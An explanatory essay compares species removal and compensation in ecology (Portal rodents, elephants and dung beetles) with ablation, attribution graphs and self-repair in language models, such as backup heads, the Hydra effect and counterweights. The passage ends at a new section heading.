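*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, uses the same inverse to find the important parts of a language model's computation, but applies it to different numbers. The researchers studied an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so they trained a substitute for the MLPs, made of units called features. Only a small share of features are active on any given text, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as basketball.

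For each text, they drew an attribution graph, which shows the direct effects of active features on one another and on the logits. They held the attention weights and the factors that rescale the stream at their original values, so within the substitute model, the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of the direct effects shown in the graph. These effects can be positive or negative. On a text about Michael Jordan, features related to basketball raised the logit for "basketball" and lowered the one for "football".

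A graph can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues score each feature's influence and discard those with the least. They first replace every direct effect by its absolute value, or set the negative ones to zero, and then scale the effects on each feature so that they sum to 1. If A now stands for this adjusted table, the influence scores come from

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The adjustment removes the signs, so the scores can't show cancellation. We can see this by treating the head and the MLP from the example as two features in such a graph, where the head outputs 1.

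| Component | Change in logit if ablated | Influence, absolute values | Influence, negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP | +2 | 0.5 | 0 |

With absolute values, the head and the MLP each account for half of the effect on the logit. The head scores 0.5 for its direct path and 1 × 0.5 for its path through the MLP. The total of 1 is the highest possible score, yet ablating the head doesn't change the logit. Setting negative effects to zero is worse in this case, because the MLP then scores zero even though it lowers the logit by 2.

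Absolute values suit the purpose of the scores, which is to decide what to keep in the graph. Discarding every feature with a net effect of zero would remove the head, and with it the source of both paths. The published procedure for simplifying graphs uses absolute values, but the remaining links keep their signs, so a reader can still see that the paths oppose each other. However, an influence score is not a prediction of what ablation will do.

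Ameisen and colleagues tested how well influence scores match the effects of ablation. They ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 texts and measured how much the other features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence score, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features identically. The scores also predicted the effect of an ablation on the model's output better than the direct effects alone did. Strong cancellation therefore can't have been typical on these texts. But they held attention fixed during the ablations and overwrote the MLP outputs over a short range of layers, which blocked some of the indirect responses. They note that this kind of test nearly guarantees agreement about direct effects.

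Other researchers have adopted similar scores. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, applies the same inverse to absolute, scaled effects. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a model knows, also sums effects over chains of every length. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) ranks individual weights by absolute effect and acknowledges that this can select connections that work against each other.

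### What exact measurement leaves open

Yodzis was pessimistic about predicting net effects because of measurement error, and researchers studying neural networks have much less of that error. An ecologist may need years of fieldwork to estimate one direct effect to within a factor of three, whereas a program called *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of every active feature on every other feature and on the logits for a given text. If W is exact, the sum of the paths is also exact, and the sign of the net effect is known. Yodzis's result is therefore a poor argument against predicting net effects in neural networks.

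Some error returns if the researcher studies a substitute for the network. For a single text, Ameisen and colleagues add the substitute's errors back in as constants so that its output matches the original's exactly, but it may still respond differently to a change. When they disturbed both models, the responses were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Direct effects that are exact for the substitute are therefore approximate for the language model.

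Nonlinearity is a deeper problem, because it remains even when a researcher measures the original network perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but can't show why the model attended to that word, because the attention weights were fixed. The model probably attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. If a researcher ablated the features for "Aunt" and let the attention weights change, the model might no longer attend to the earlier "Sally". This effect would travel through a path that is missing from the graph.

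Features that are inactive on a text can also matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about a famous athlete, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the attribution graph leaves them out by default. Ablating the features that suppress them may activate them and change the answer, which can't be predicted from a table of direct effects between active features.

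Even in a perfectly linear network with exact measurements, a single net number remains ambiguous. A net effect of zero may mean that a component does nothing or that it has two large effects in opposite directions. *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (2026), which deals with statistical studies of cause and effect, proposes reporting the amount of cancellation next to the net effect. In its example, a treatment raises a health risk by 0.10 directly and by 0.60 through blood pressure, and lowers it by 0.55 through inflammation. The net effect is 0.15, but the sizes of the three effects add up to 1.25. The degree of suppression is

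1 − 0.15 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88

so 88 percent of the combined effect cancels out. A value of 0 would mean that all the paths push in the same direction.

A researcher can calculate the same measure for a linear network by using the inverse twice, once with the signed table W and once with the absolute values of its entries, without scaling them. The first gives the net effect and the second gives the combined size of all the paths. For the head in the example, these are 0 and 4, so the suppression is complete. A head with no effects at all would have 0 and 0, but ablating it would give the same result as ablating the head in the example.

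A suppression value depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. An MLP that lowers a logit by 2 may contain some neurons that together raise it by 3 and others that together lower it by 5. If the researcher treats those neurons as separate components, the combined size of the paths through the MLP rises from 2 to 8, while the net effect stays the same. Two suppression values are therefore comparable only if the networks were divided in the same way.

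## Compensation in ecological communities

Removing a species can also do little damage because the remaining species compensate, much as a neural network's components seem to in self-repair. Compensation is the share of the removed species' contribution that the others make up. If a species ate 70 kilograms of seeds a year on a plot, and the other species eat an extra 28 kilograms a year once it is gone, compensation is 40 percent.

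This measure requires an outcome that can be summed across species, such as seeds eaten. It would not work for Paine's species count at Mukkaw Bay, because the starfish were only one species in that count but affected many of the others.

Redundancy is the capacity of other species to replace a lost one, whether or not they do. Gonzalez and Loreau (2009), in *The Causes and Consequences of Compensatory Dynamics in Ecological Communities*, prefer the word "degeneracy" when the species differ in structure but can do the same job. A species that could replace a lost one may still fail to compensate, for instance because it has never reached the site or because a drought keeps its numbers down.

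The other species may also increase for unrelated reasons, such as a wet winter that produces more seeds. If they eat 28 kilograms more on the removal plot than the year before, but also 25 kilograms more on a control plot, the removal accounts for only 3 kilograms. Even that difference could be due to chance unless the ecologist has enough plots and years.

### Kangaroo rats at Portal

An experiment near Portal, in the Arizona desert, has tracked compensation for decades. *Long-term monitoring and experimental manipulation of a Chihuahuan Desert ecosystem near Portal* (Ernest, Valone and Brown, 2009) describes its 24 fenced plots, each 50 metres square. Since 1977, researchers have kept kangaroo rats out of some of them. Kangaroo rats are the largest seed-eating rodents there and the dominant competitors, and some ecologists have called them a keystone guild. The fences around the removal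 plots have holes 1.9 centimetres square, which let in smaller rodents but not kangaroo rats. The fences around the control plots have holes big enough for every species, so the fence itself should have much the same effect on both.

The researchers trap, identify and weigh the rodents every month. Diaz and Ernest (2021), in *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, used the records from 1988 to 2020 for four plots of each kind. They estimated each animal's energy use from its weight:

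energy use = 5.69 × (weight in grams)^0.75

An 80-gram rodent therefore uses about twice as much energy as a 30-gram one, although it weighs 2.7 times as much. Adding up the animals gives the energy use of each species, and from these totals they calculated

compensation = (small rodents' use on removal plots − small rodents' use on control plots) ÷ kangaroo rats' use on control plots

This would miss any animals that ate more without getting heavier. Gonzalez and Loreau note that such changes in behaviour or physiology can also compensate for a lost species.

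Ernest and Brown (2001) reported in *Delayed compensation for missing keystone species by colonization* that the other rodents left most of the kangaroo rats' food unused for almost 20 years. From 1988 to mid-1997, compensation averaged 18 percent (95 percent interval 8 to 29). Then the site was colonised by *Chaetodipus baileyi*, a pocket mouse similar in size to a kangaroo rat. It soon accounted for 72 percent of energy use on the removal plots but only 11 percent on the control plots, where it had to compete with kangaroo rats. Compensation rose to an average of 58 percent (48 to 67) between 1997 and 2010. Early in that period, Ernest and Brown wrote that the newcomer compensated "almost completely", but the average through 2010 was lower.

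Around 2010, after a period of poor plant growth and low rodent numbers, the pocket mouse became scarce. No other species took its place, and compensation fell to 28 percent (17 to 38) for the decade to 2020, which is not detectably different from the level before the mouse arrived. The pocket mouse prefers shrubbier ground than kangaroo rats do, and Diaz and Ernest suggest that the site was always marginal habitat for it. The mouse was still present after 2010 but no longer compensated for the loss of kangaroo rats, so redundancy depends on conditions as well as on which species are present. The experiment would have shown kangaroo rats to be largely replaceable if it had ended in 2005, but not if it had ended in 1995 or 2015.

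There were only four plots of each kind, so the averages are less certain than the intervals suggest. When Diaz and Ernest analysed the removal plots separately, the estimates barely changed, but the interval for the middle period widened to between 23 and 92 percent. The rise in 1997 and the fall in 2010 remained clear because they were changes over time within the same plots.

### From compensation to loss

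The loss from a removal follows from two quantities. Let K be the kangaroo rats' energy use on the control plots, S the small rodents' energy use there, and c the compensation. On the removal plots, the small rodents use S + cK. Total energy use is therefore lower by K − cK, and dividing by the total on the control plots gives

loss = K/(K + S) × (1 − c) = share × (1 − compensation)

Here "share" means the kangaroo rats' share of energy use where they are present. Diaz and Ernest report an energy ratio, total use on the removal plots divided by total use on the control plots, which should equal 1 minus the loss. The table compares the equation's results with their figures, all in percent.

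| Period | Kangaroo rats' share | Compensation | Predicted loss | Predicted energy ratio | Reported energy ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 92 | 18 | 75 | 25 | 30 (20–40) |
| 1997–2010 | 72 | 58 | 30 | 70 | 71 (62–79) |
| 2010–2020 | 70 | 28 | 50 | 50 | 50 (40–60) |

The later predictions are within about a point of the reported ratios, but the earliest is five points too low. The equation is exact for a single month's trapping if there are no kangaroo rats on the removal plots, but it may not hold for averages over many months. For example, if the share is 100 percent and compensation 40 percent in one month, and 80 percent and zero in the next, the losses are 60 and 80 percent, which average 70. But with the average share of 90 percent and average compensation of 20 percent, the equation gives a loss of 72 percent.

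The figures in the table also come from different statistical models, because Diaz and Ernest could not use the same kind of model for the share as for the other two quantities. In their plot-by-plot analysis, the share in the earliest period was 98 percent rather than 92. Using that figure would lower the predicted ratio by another five points, so the choice of model can change the prediction by about as much as the gap. Stray kangaroo rats may also have contributed. Researchers removed any they caught on the wrong plots, but a stray that was counted in total energy use would raise the reported ratio without raising compensation. Strays would probably matter most in the years when kangaroo rats dominated the site. We can't tell from the published averages how much each cause contributed, though the prediction of 25 percent is within the reported interval.

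The equation has two unknowns, share and compensation, so a measured loss alone can't determine either. A loss of 10 percent could come from a species with a 10 percent share and no compensation, a 20 percent share and 50 percent compensation, or even a 100 percent share and 90 percent compensation. In the invented system, part A's loss of 5 percent came from a 50 percent share and 90 percent compensation.

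Changes in a loss are ambiguous in the same way. At Portal, the reported loss fell from 70 percent in the earliest period to 50 percent in the latest. Diaz and Ernest attribute this mainly to kangaroo rats' smaller share of energy use, rather than to other rodents becoming better at replacing them. Shrubs had spread across the site, which probably gave small rodents more of the cover they like to feed in, and these rodents used a larger share of the energy even where kangaroo rats were present. If only the kangaroo rats' share had changed, from 92 to 70 percent, the predicted loss would have fallen from 75 to 57 percent. The rise in compensation from 18 to 28 percent, which may be due to chance, accounts for the further drop from 57 to 50 percent.

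Diaz and Ernest could separate the two because they knew how much energy each species used on both kinds of plot. With only the totals, they would have seen the loss change twice but could not have explained why.

### How common compensation is

Much of the evidence on compensation comes from communities where nobody removed any species. When species compete for the same limited food, some might increase as others decline. Houlahan, Currie and colleagues (2007), in *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities*, looked for this pattern in 41 communities and found that species tended to rise and fall together. They concluded that temperature, rainfall and other outside conditions affect year-to-year changes more than competition does.

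Their test used the variance ratio:

variance ratio = variance of the total ÷ sum of the species' variances

The variance ratio is the variance of the community's total abundance divided by the sum of the individual species' variances. If two species each have a variance of 1, that sum is 2. If one always rises by as much as the other falls, the total never changes and the ratio is 0. If they vary independently, the total has a variance of 2 and the ratio is 1. If they always rise and fall together by the same amount, the total has a variance of 4 and the ratio is 2.

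Gonzalez and Loreau thought the conclusion was premature. By their account, 31 of the 41 data sets tended towards positive covariance, but Houlahan and colleagues had not tested whether any of the ratios differed from what would be expected by chance. A test can also find compensation where there is none if it ignores the fact that numbers in one year usually resemble those of the year before. They cite a study of fisheries in which ignoring this would have led to that error.

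Competition is also hard to infer from such patterns. *The utility of covariances* (Houlahan, Cottenie and colleagues, 2008) responded to simulations by Ranta and colleagues in which negative covariance was sometimes absent between strongly competing species and sometimes present between species that didn't compete.

The result can depend on what ecologists measure. The Portal data in the 2007 survey did not include the rodents. Ernest, Brown and colleagues (2008) found in *Zero Sum, the Niche, and Metacommunities* that the numbers of different rodent species at Portal covaried positively, while their energy use covaried negatively. Between the late 1970s and 2002, the average rodent there shrank from about 80 to 30 grams as smaller species replaced larger ones. The number of rodents almost doubled, but their total energy use showed no trend. Headcounts are a poor guide to how much food each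 species takes because an 80-gram rodent counts the same as a 30-gram one.

Ernest and colleagues trace the negative covariance in energy use to the slow change from grassland to shrubland, which favoured some species over others. In *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities*, Picó, Almaraz and Godoy (2026) warn that opposite long-term trends like these can make compensation look more important than it is. A species that declines because its habitat is disappearing may be replaced by one that benefits from the new habitat, even if neither affects the other.

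Picó and colleagues examined 124 communities of mammals, birds and reptiles. In 84 percent of them, the species' numbers were positively correlated on average, and communities in which opposing changes kept the total steady were rare. In many communities the total was still fairly steady because it included many species whose ups and downs did not quite coincide. This effect, which they call statistical averaging, does not require any species to respond to the loss of another. The study used numbers or densities, usually from one count a year, so it could have missed compensation in energy use or within a season.

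The evidence from 2007 and 2026 indicates that most species fluctuate together from year to year, but we can infer little from this about what happens after a removal. Gonzalez and Loreau distinguish compensatory dynamics, in which species repeatedly rise and fall in opposition as conditions vary, from compensation, the community's adjustment to a sustained press. A community can have either without the other. For example, two rodent species might both do well in wet years and badly in dry ones, but if an ecologist fenced one out, the other might still take over most of its food.

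Evidence about lasting losses is more mixed. Gonzalez and Loreau describe skate fisheries in the north-east Atlantic where two species disappeared and three large ones declined, but smaller skates increased enough to keep the total catch stable. There was no similar sea without these losses to compare against, though the species' overlapping diets make compensation plausible. In a laboratory experiment, total biomass stayed the same when researchers reduced the number of species, but there was no compensation in another experiment, where researchers warmed communities of two species. These cases show that compensation can be large, but they are too few and varied to give a typical figure.

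### Elephants and dung beetles

In *Importance of elephants for dung beetle biodiversity and ecosystem functions*, Gijsman, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report a removal with little sign of compensation. Dung beetles eat and breed in the dung of large mammals, and at the Mpala Research Centre in Kenya, fences have kept these mammals out of one-hectare plots since 2008. After 15 years, plots without elephants had 67 percent fewer dung beetles than open plots, 51 percent less beetle biomass and 23 percent fewer beetle species, according to the University of Florida's *Study finds elephant loss sets off ecosystem chain reaction* (2026). Dung also broke down more slowly in the plots without elephants, and beetles dispersed fewer seeds.

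A 67 percent loss alone can't rule out compensation, for the same reason as at Portal. If smaller herbivores had replaced a fifth of the elephants' contribution, the loss would imply that elephants had supported 84 percent of the beetles. But the researchers also had plots that kept out every herbivore of 5 kilograms or more. If smaller herbivores had been compensating for the missing elephants, also fencing them out should have caused another large fall in beetles. Gijsman and colleagues found little added effect, so these animals can't have been supporting many beetles on the plots without elephants.

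The fence that kept out elephants also kept out giraffes, according to the study's published dataset, *Data and code from* (2026), so the fences alone can't separate the effects of the two animals. The evidence for elephants comes from another experiment, in which the researchers baited traps with different kinds of dung and caught far more beetles with elephant dung than with any other.

That preference also helps explain why other animals did not compensate. UC Merced's *Elephant Dung Piles are Crucial to Biodiversity, Study Shows* (2026) reports that beetles favoured elephant dung even when the researchers controlled for quantity. Two nearby sites where livestock had largely replaced elephants had more dung piles than Mpala but fewer beetles. Cattle and other animals may therefore make up the number of dung piles but not provide what beetles get from elephant dung. The comparison also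 partly answers the objection that beetles can fly in and out of a one-hectare plot, although the livestock sites may differ from Mpala in other ways.

Fifteen years may be too short to rule out a later replacement, since the pocket mouse took about 18 years to reach Portal. The fences also limit which animals could ever compensate. The pocket mouse could replace kangaroo rats only because it fitted through a 1.9-centimetre hole, and the fences in Kenya would keep out any newcomer as large as an elephant.

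## Compensation inside neural networks

At Portal, compensation depended on animals breeding and on a new species reaching the site. A network can compensate for a lost component within a single forward pass, because later components receive a different input and so produce a different output, even though their weights stay fixed.

Suppose a late head attends to the word "Mary" with a strength of 0.9 if no earlier head has copied that name to the output, and 0.1 if one has. When a researcher ablates the earlier head, the late head's attention rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and it copies the name instead, although the rule that determines its attention has not changed.

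### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first documented this compensation in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences that begin "When Mary and John went to the store" and break off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name averaged 3.56 higher than that for the wrong one.

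Wang and colleagues traced most of the computation to 26 attention heads. They called three heads near the end "name movers" because these heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Two other heads attend to the right name but lower its logit.

To check that they had not missed any name movers, they ablated all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same structure and three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information about who should receive the drink. To their surprise, the margin between the two names fell by only 5 percent.

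They then looked for the heads that had the largest direct effect on the logits after the ablation, and called the top eight "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these heads had closely resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, one had mostly copied the wrong name, and one had seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal in 2026 and found a somewhat larger loss. The margin fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11 percent, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise was protecting the answer, the researchers ablated the name movers again and froze the backups at their usual outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups did at least part of the repair. This drop was only about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, perhaps because other components partly offset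 the freezing too.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a Google DeepMind language model with seven billion weights, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one attention layer or MLP layer at a time, replacing its outputs with those it had produced on other prompts, and recorded the direct effect of every layer before and after each ablation.

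McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause. They had expected at least that much damage, because ablation may also disrupt later layers that use the layer's output. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the logit of the model's answer by more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

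Late MLP layers, which often lowered the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Later attention layers contributed more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early. When the ablated layer was layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs lowering the answer's logit less.

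McGrath and colleagues considered the hypothesis that dropout causes compensation disproved. Their result shows that compensation can develop without dropout, though dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. It doesn't explain why networks learn to compensate, since nobody ablates a model's layers in ordinary use and the ability to withstand ablation seems to waste weights. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component, which would favour networks that can cope without it.

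### Measuring self-repair

Both studies used narrow sets of sentences. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the effect also occurs on ordinary text, and with single heads instead of whole layers. They ran models of several sizes and families, in most cases on a million tokens, and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. For the logit of the correct next token, they defined

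self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Dividing this by the head's original direct effect gives 60 percent, which corresponds to the measure of compensation at Portal. The loss is again the contribution multiplied by 1 minus the compensation, or 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the two cases differ in three important ways.

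At Portal, Diaz and Ernest added up the extra energy that the other rodents used. Self-repair is instead the change in output that remains after subtracting the ablated head's direct effect, so it can combine gains and losses. If one later head makes up 0.3 but another contributes 0.3 less because it needed the ablated head's output, self-repair is zero.

Unlike the amount a rodent eats, a component's contribution to the answer can be negative. The component can therefore compensate for an ablation just by making its contribution less negative, as the late MLP layers did.

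The percentage is also unstable when the direct effect is small. If a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and ablating the head happens to raise that logit by 0.1, compensation is 1,100 percent. Rushing and Nanda therefore mostly reported amounts instead of percentages, and for many of their results they used only the 2 percent of tokens on which a head had its largest direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of every model they tested. On average it was partial, so ablation still did some damage. But it varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. They thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all this.

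### Repair by rescaling

One form of compensation can occur even if none of the remaining components changes its output. Just before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left.

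If the divisor is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The 2 percent change in scale therefore offsets 38 percent of the loss of the head's contribution.

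In each layer of the Pythia models, a family built for research, the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel, so only the final rescaling can compensate for the loss of a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair after ablating last-layer heads. For one such head, the rescaling divisor shrank on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and every token under zero ablation. For another, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been increasing it.

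Rescaling is estimated to offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. The estimate is rough because each token's percentage had to be limited to the range 0 to 100 to get a usable average.

An ecologist can produce a similar effect by reporting percentages. Suppose barnacles cover 20 square centimetres of a rock and mussels cover 80. If the ecologist scrapes off half the mussels, the barnacles' share of the occupied space rises from 20 to 33 percent, even though the barnacles have not grown. In a network, researchers can prevent this effect by holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation.

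### Less suppression and more attention

Other repair comes from components that lower the logit of whatever the model is about to predict. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of the two GPT-2 heads that lower the logit of the correct name. On the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. This head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war". McDougall and colleagues found that this behaviour accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on ordinary text.

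In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", and the suppressing head lowers the logit of that name too. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the head has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to the two suppressing heads. These heads also compensate for each other. If a researcher ablates the earlier one, the later one often suppresses more.

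Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that behave similarly. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of a small Pythia model and identified the neuron that compensated most for the ablation on each token. In most cases this neuron had been lowering the correct logit, and it did so less after the ablation. In a version of Llama with 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest compensating neuron alone restored 10 percent of a head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But different neurons compensated on different texts. In the Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, so a researcher could not prevent the compensation by ablating a short, fixed list of neurons.

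The backup name movers compensate by attending more to the name. McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to work out how the name movers' output affects attention in later heads.

| Later head | Attention to "Mary" when the name movers are gone | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | Falls | Lowers its logit | Lowers the logit less |
| Backup name mover | Rises | Raises its logit | Raises the logit more |

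McDougall and colleagues also removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the name. This made little difference to most backup heads, so these heads must be responding to other information in the output, which they did not identify.

Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation called iterative inference, in which each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads could copy the name, and the first to do so also writes a signal that the name has been copied. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name. In support, they report that the backup heads copy names on other texts, and that they start doing so in this task when given the stream that the name movers normally read. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

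### A switch or a slope

Researchers disagree about what these later components were doing before the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups as dormant until the ablation activates them. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a toy network in which one part outputs nothing while another is working and takes over completely when that other part stops. Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that compensation is already present in the intact model as a fixed tendency to oppose the ablated component, and that ablation releases this opposition.

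An ordinary ablation can't distinguish between these accounts because it compares only two states. A component's value can rise from one state to the other whether the component switches on below some threshold or responds in proportion to the loss. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually on their dose scale, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal from the opposite statement.

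Their four models were versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In each, the one or two main neurons for the true-or-false task carried a little over half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different doses and measured how much each of various later units contributed to the correct verdict. A unit here is a neuron or a similarly small part of a head or MLP. Within the normal range of doses, the contributions were close to a straight line:

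E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later unit's contribution at dose λ, "own" is its contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is the slope. If γ is positive, the unit passes the signal on, and they call it a relay. If γ is negative, its contribution rises as the signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight.

Their fitted lines for two neurons in Mistral show how different two counterweights can be.

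| Neuron | own | γ | Contribution at +1 (intact) | At 0 (neutral) | At −1 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In layer 31 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |
| In layer 24 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |

The neuron in layer 31 makes the correct verdict less likely in the intact model. Moving the signal to neutral raises the neuron's contribution by about 0.4, but its effect is still negative. A researcher who saw only this rise could mistake the neuron for a backup that compensates for the change in the signal.

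The neuron in layer 24 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and more as the signal weakens. By that measure it is a dormant backup, but it also fits the line well, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A unit can be silent in the intact model because its own contribution and its response to the signal cancel there. A negative slope shows that the response was already built in, but only the sum of own and γ shows whether the unit was opposing the answer.

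### How well the line holds

Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The share of the variation that the lines explained at these new doses ranged from 65 percent in Mistral to 91 percent in Llama.

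Units also tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights more closely matched the pattern the main neurons write, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the response is a property of the trained network, though the closeness of this match predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 Small with the sentences about two people, varying the signal from two of the three name movers. Ten of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified come late enough in the model to respond. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of these were backup name movers. The head that suppresses copying had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the other three heads, two barely responded and one had a curved response. That response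 became linear when the researchers also controlled the main suppressing head, which suggests that much of the signal had been reaching the curved-response head through the suppressing head.

The evidence has several limits, most of which Ahmad and colleagues point out. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight. A gently curved line through the same three points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off. The researchers also chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units. Finally, they accept that some components may have almost no response in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, and their results do not rule this out.

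Even so, most of the units they tested do not behave much like a sudden switch. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups as dormant, but it also found that their response grew as more name movers were ablated. Rescaling is not the main cause in either study. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance when the researchers held the divisor fixed. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5 percent of the changes they checked. Their figure is compatible with the 30 percent that Rushing and Nanda found, because Rushing and Nanda's ablations usually shrink the stream, while changing the dose does not necessarily do so.

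### Is the importance 1 or 0.3?

Suppose a component adds 1 to the correct logit, and a later counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the component, the counterweight stops subtracting, and the logit falls by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda use the same figures to explain how the loss of this opposing effect produces self-repair. The logit would also fall by 0.3 with no counterweight if a backup, inactive in the intact model, added 0.7 after the ablation.

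| | With a counterweight | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Component's direct effect | 1 | 1 |
| Later part, intact model | −0.7 | 0 |
| Total, intact model | 0.3 | 1 |
| Later part, after ablation | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total, after ablation | 0 | 0.7 |
| Loss from ablation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The loss and the self-repair are the same in both cases, but 70 percent of the original total survives with the backup and none survives with the counterweight, so "repair" is a misleading word for the second case. Ablating only the later part would tell the two cases apart. The total would rise from 0.3 to 1 if that part is a counterweight, and stay at 1 if it is a backup.

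The component with the counterweight arguably has an importance of 1, because it writes that much towards the answer and an explanation of how the model reaches the answer has to include it. A researcher who kept only components with an ablation loss above 0.5 would leave it out. The counterweight may also be absent on other inputs. The head that suppresses copying acts on words that have already appeared in the text, so it would not oppose a component that predicts a new word in the same way.

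The argument for 0.3 is that the counterweight subtracts 0.7 only because the component is there, so the subtraction is one of the component's effects. Leaving it out would exaggerate how much the answer depends on the component. An engineer who wants to know what the model would lose without the component needs the net figure. In this case, ablation does not underestimate the component's importance, because the counterweight was already subtracting 0.7 in the intact model.

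The dispute about standing opposition therefore matters for measuring importance. If the later part was already offsetting the component before the ablation, 0.3 is both the loss from removing the component and its net contribution in the intact model. If the later part is a backup that acts only after the ablation, a researcher who reports 0.3 as the component's contribution leaves out most of it. McGrath and colleagues ask a similar question about responsibility, and suggest that philosophical work on what counts as the actual cause of an event might help to answer it.

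Researchers don't always need an exact measure of importance. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will often leave them at the top of the ranking. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly kept or discarded, especially if the network compensates much more for some than for others.

### Why rodents are different

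The kangaroo rats at Portal also suppressed other rodents, and the pocket mouse took a far larger share of the energy on plots without kangaroo rats. Release from suppression therefore happens in ecosystems as well as in networks. But the mouse population had to arrive, breed and survive, so compensation came late and later faded. A closer parallel to a network would be a mouse that eats more on the first night after the removal because more seeds are left on the ground.

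If a researcher restores a network's ablated head and reruns the same text, the later heads immediately return to their original outputs. Repeating the ablation on that text a year later would give the same result, because no new component can arrive and training has already fixed how strongly each existing one can respond. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation varies between tokens, much as ecologists at Portal found that it varied between decades, so a researcher who wants to know how dependable the compensation is has to test the network on more text.

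## Removing several parts at once

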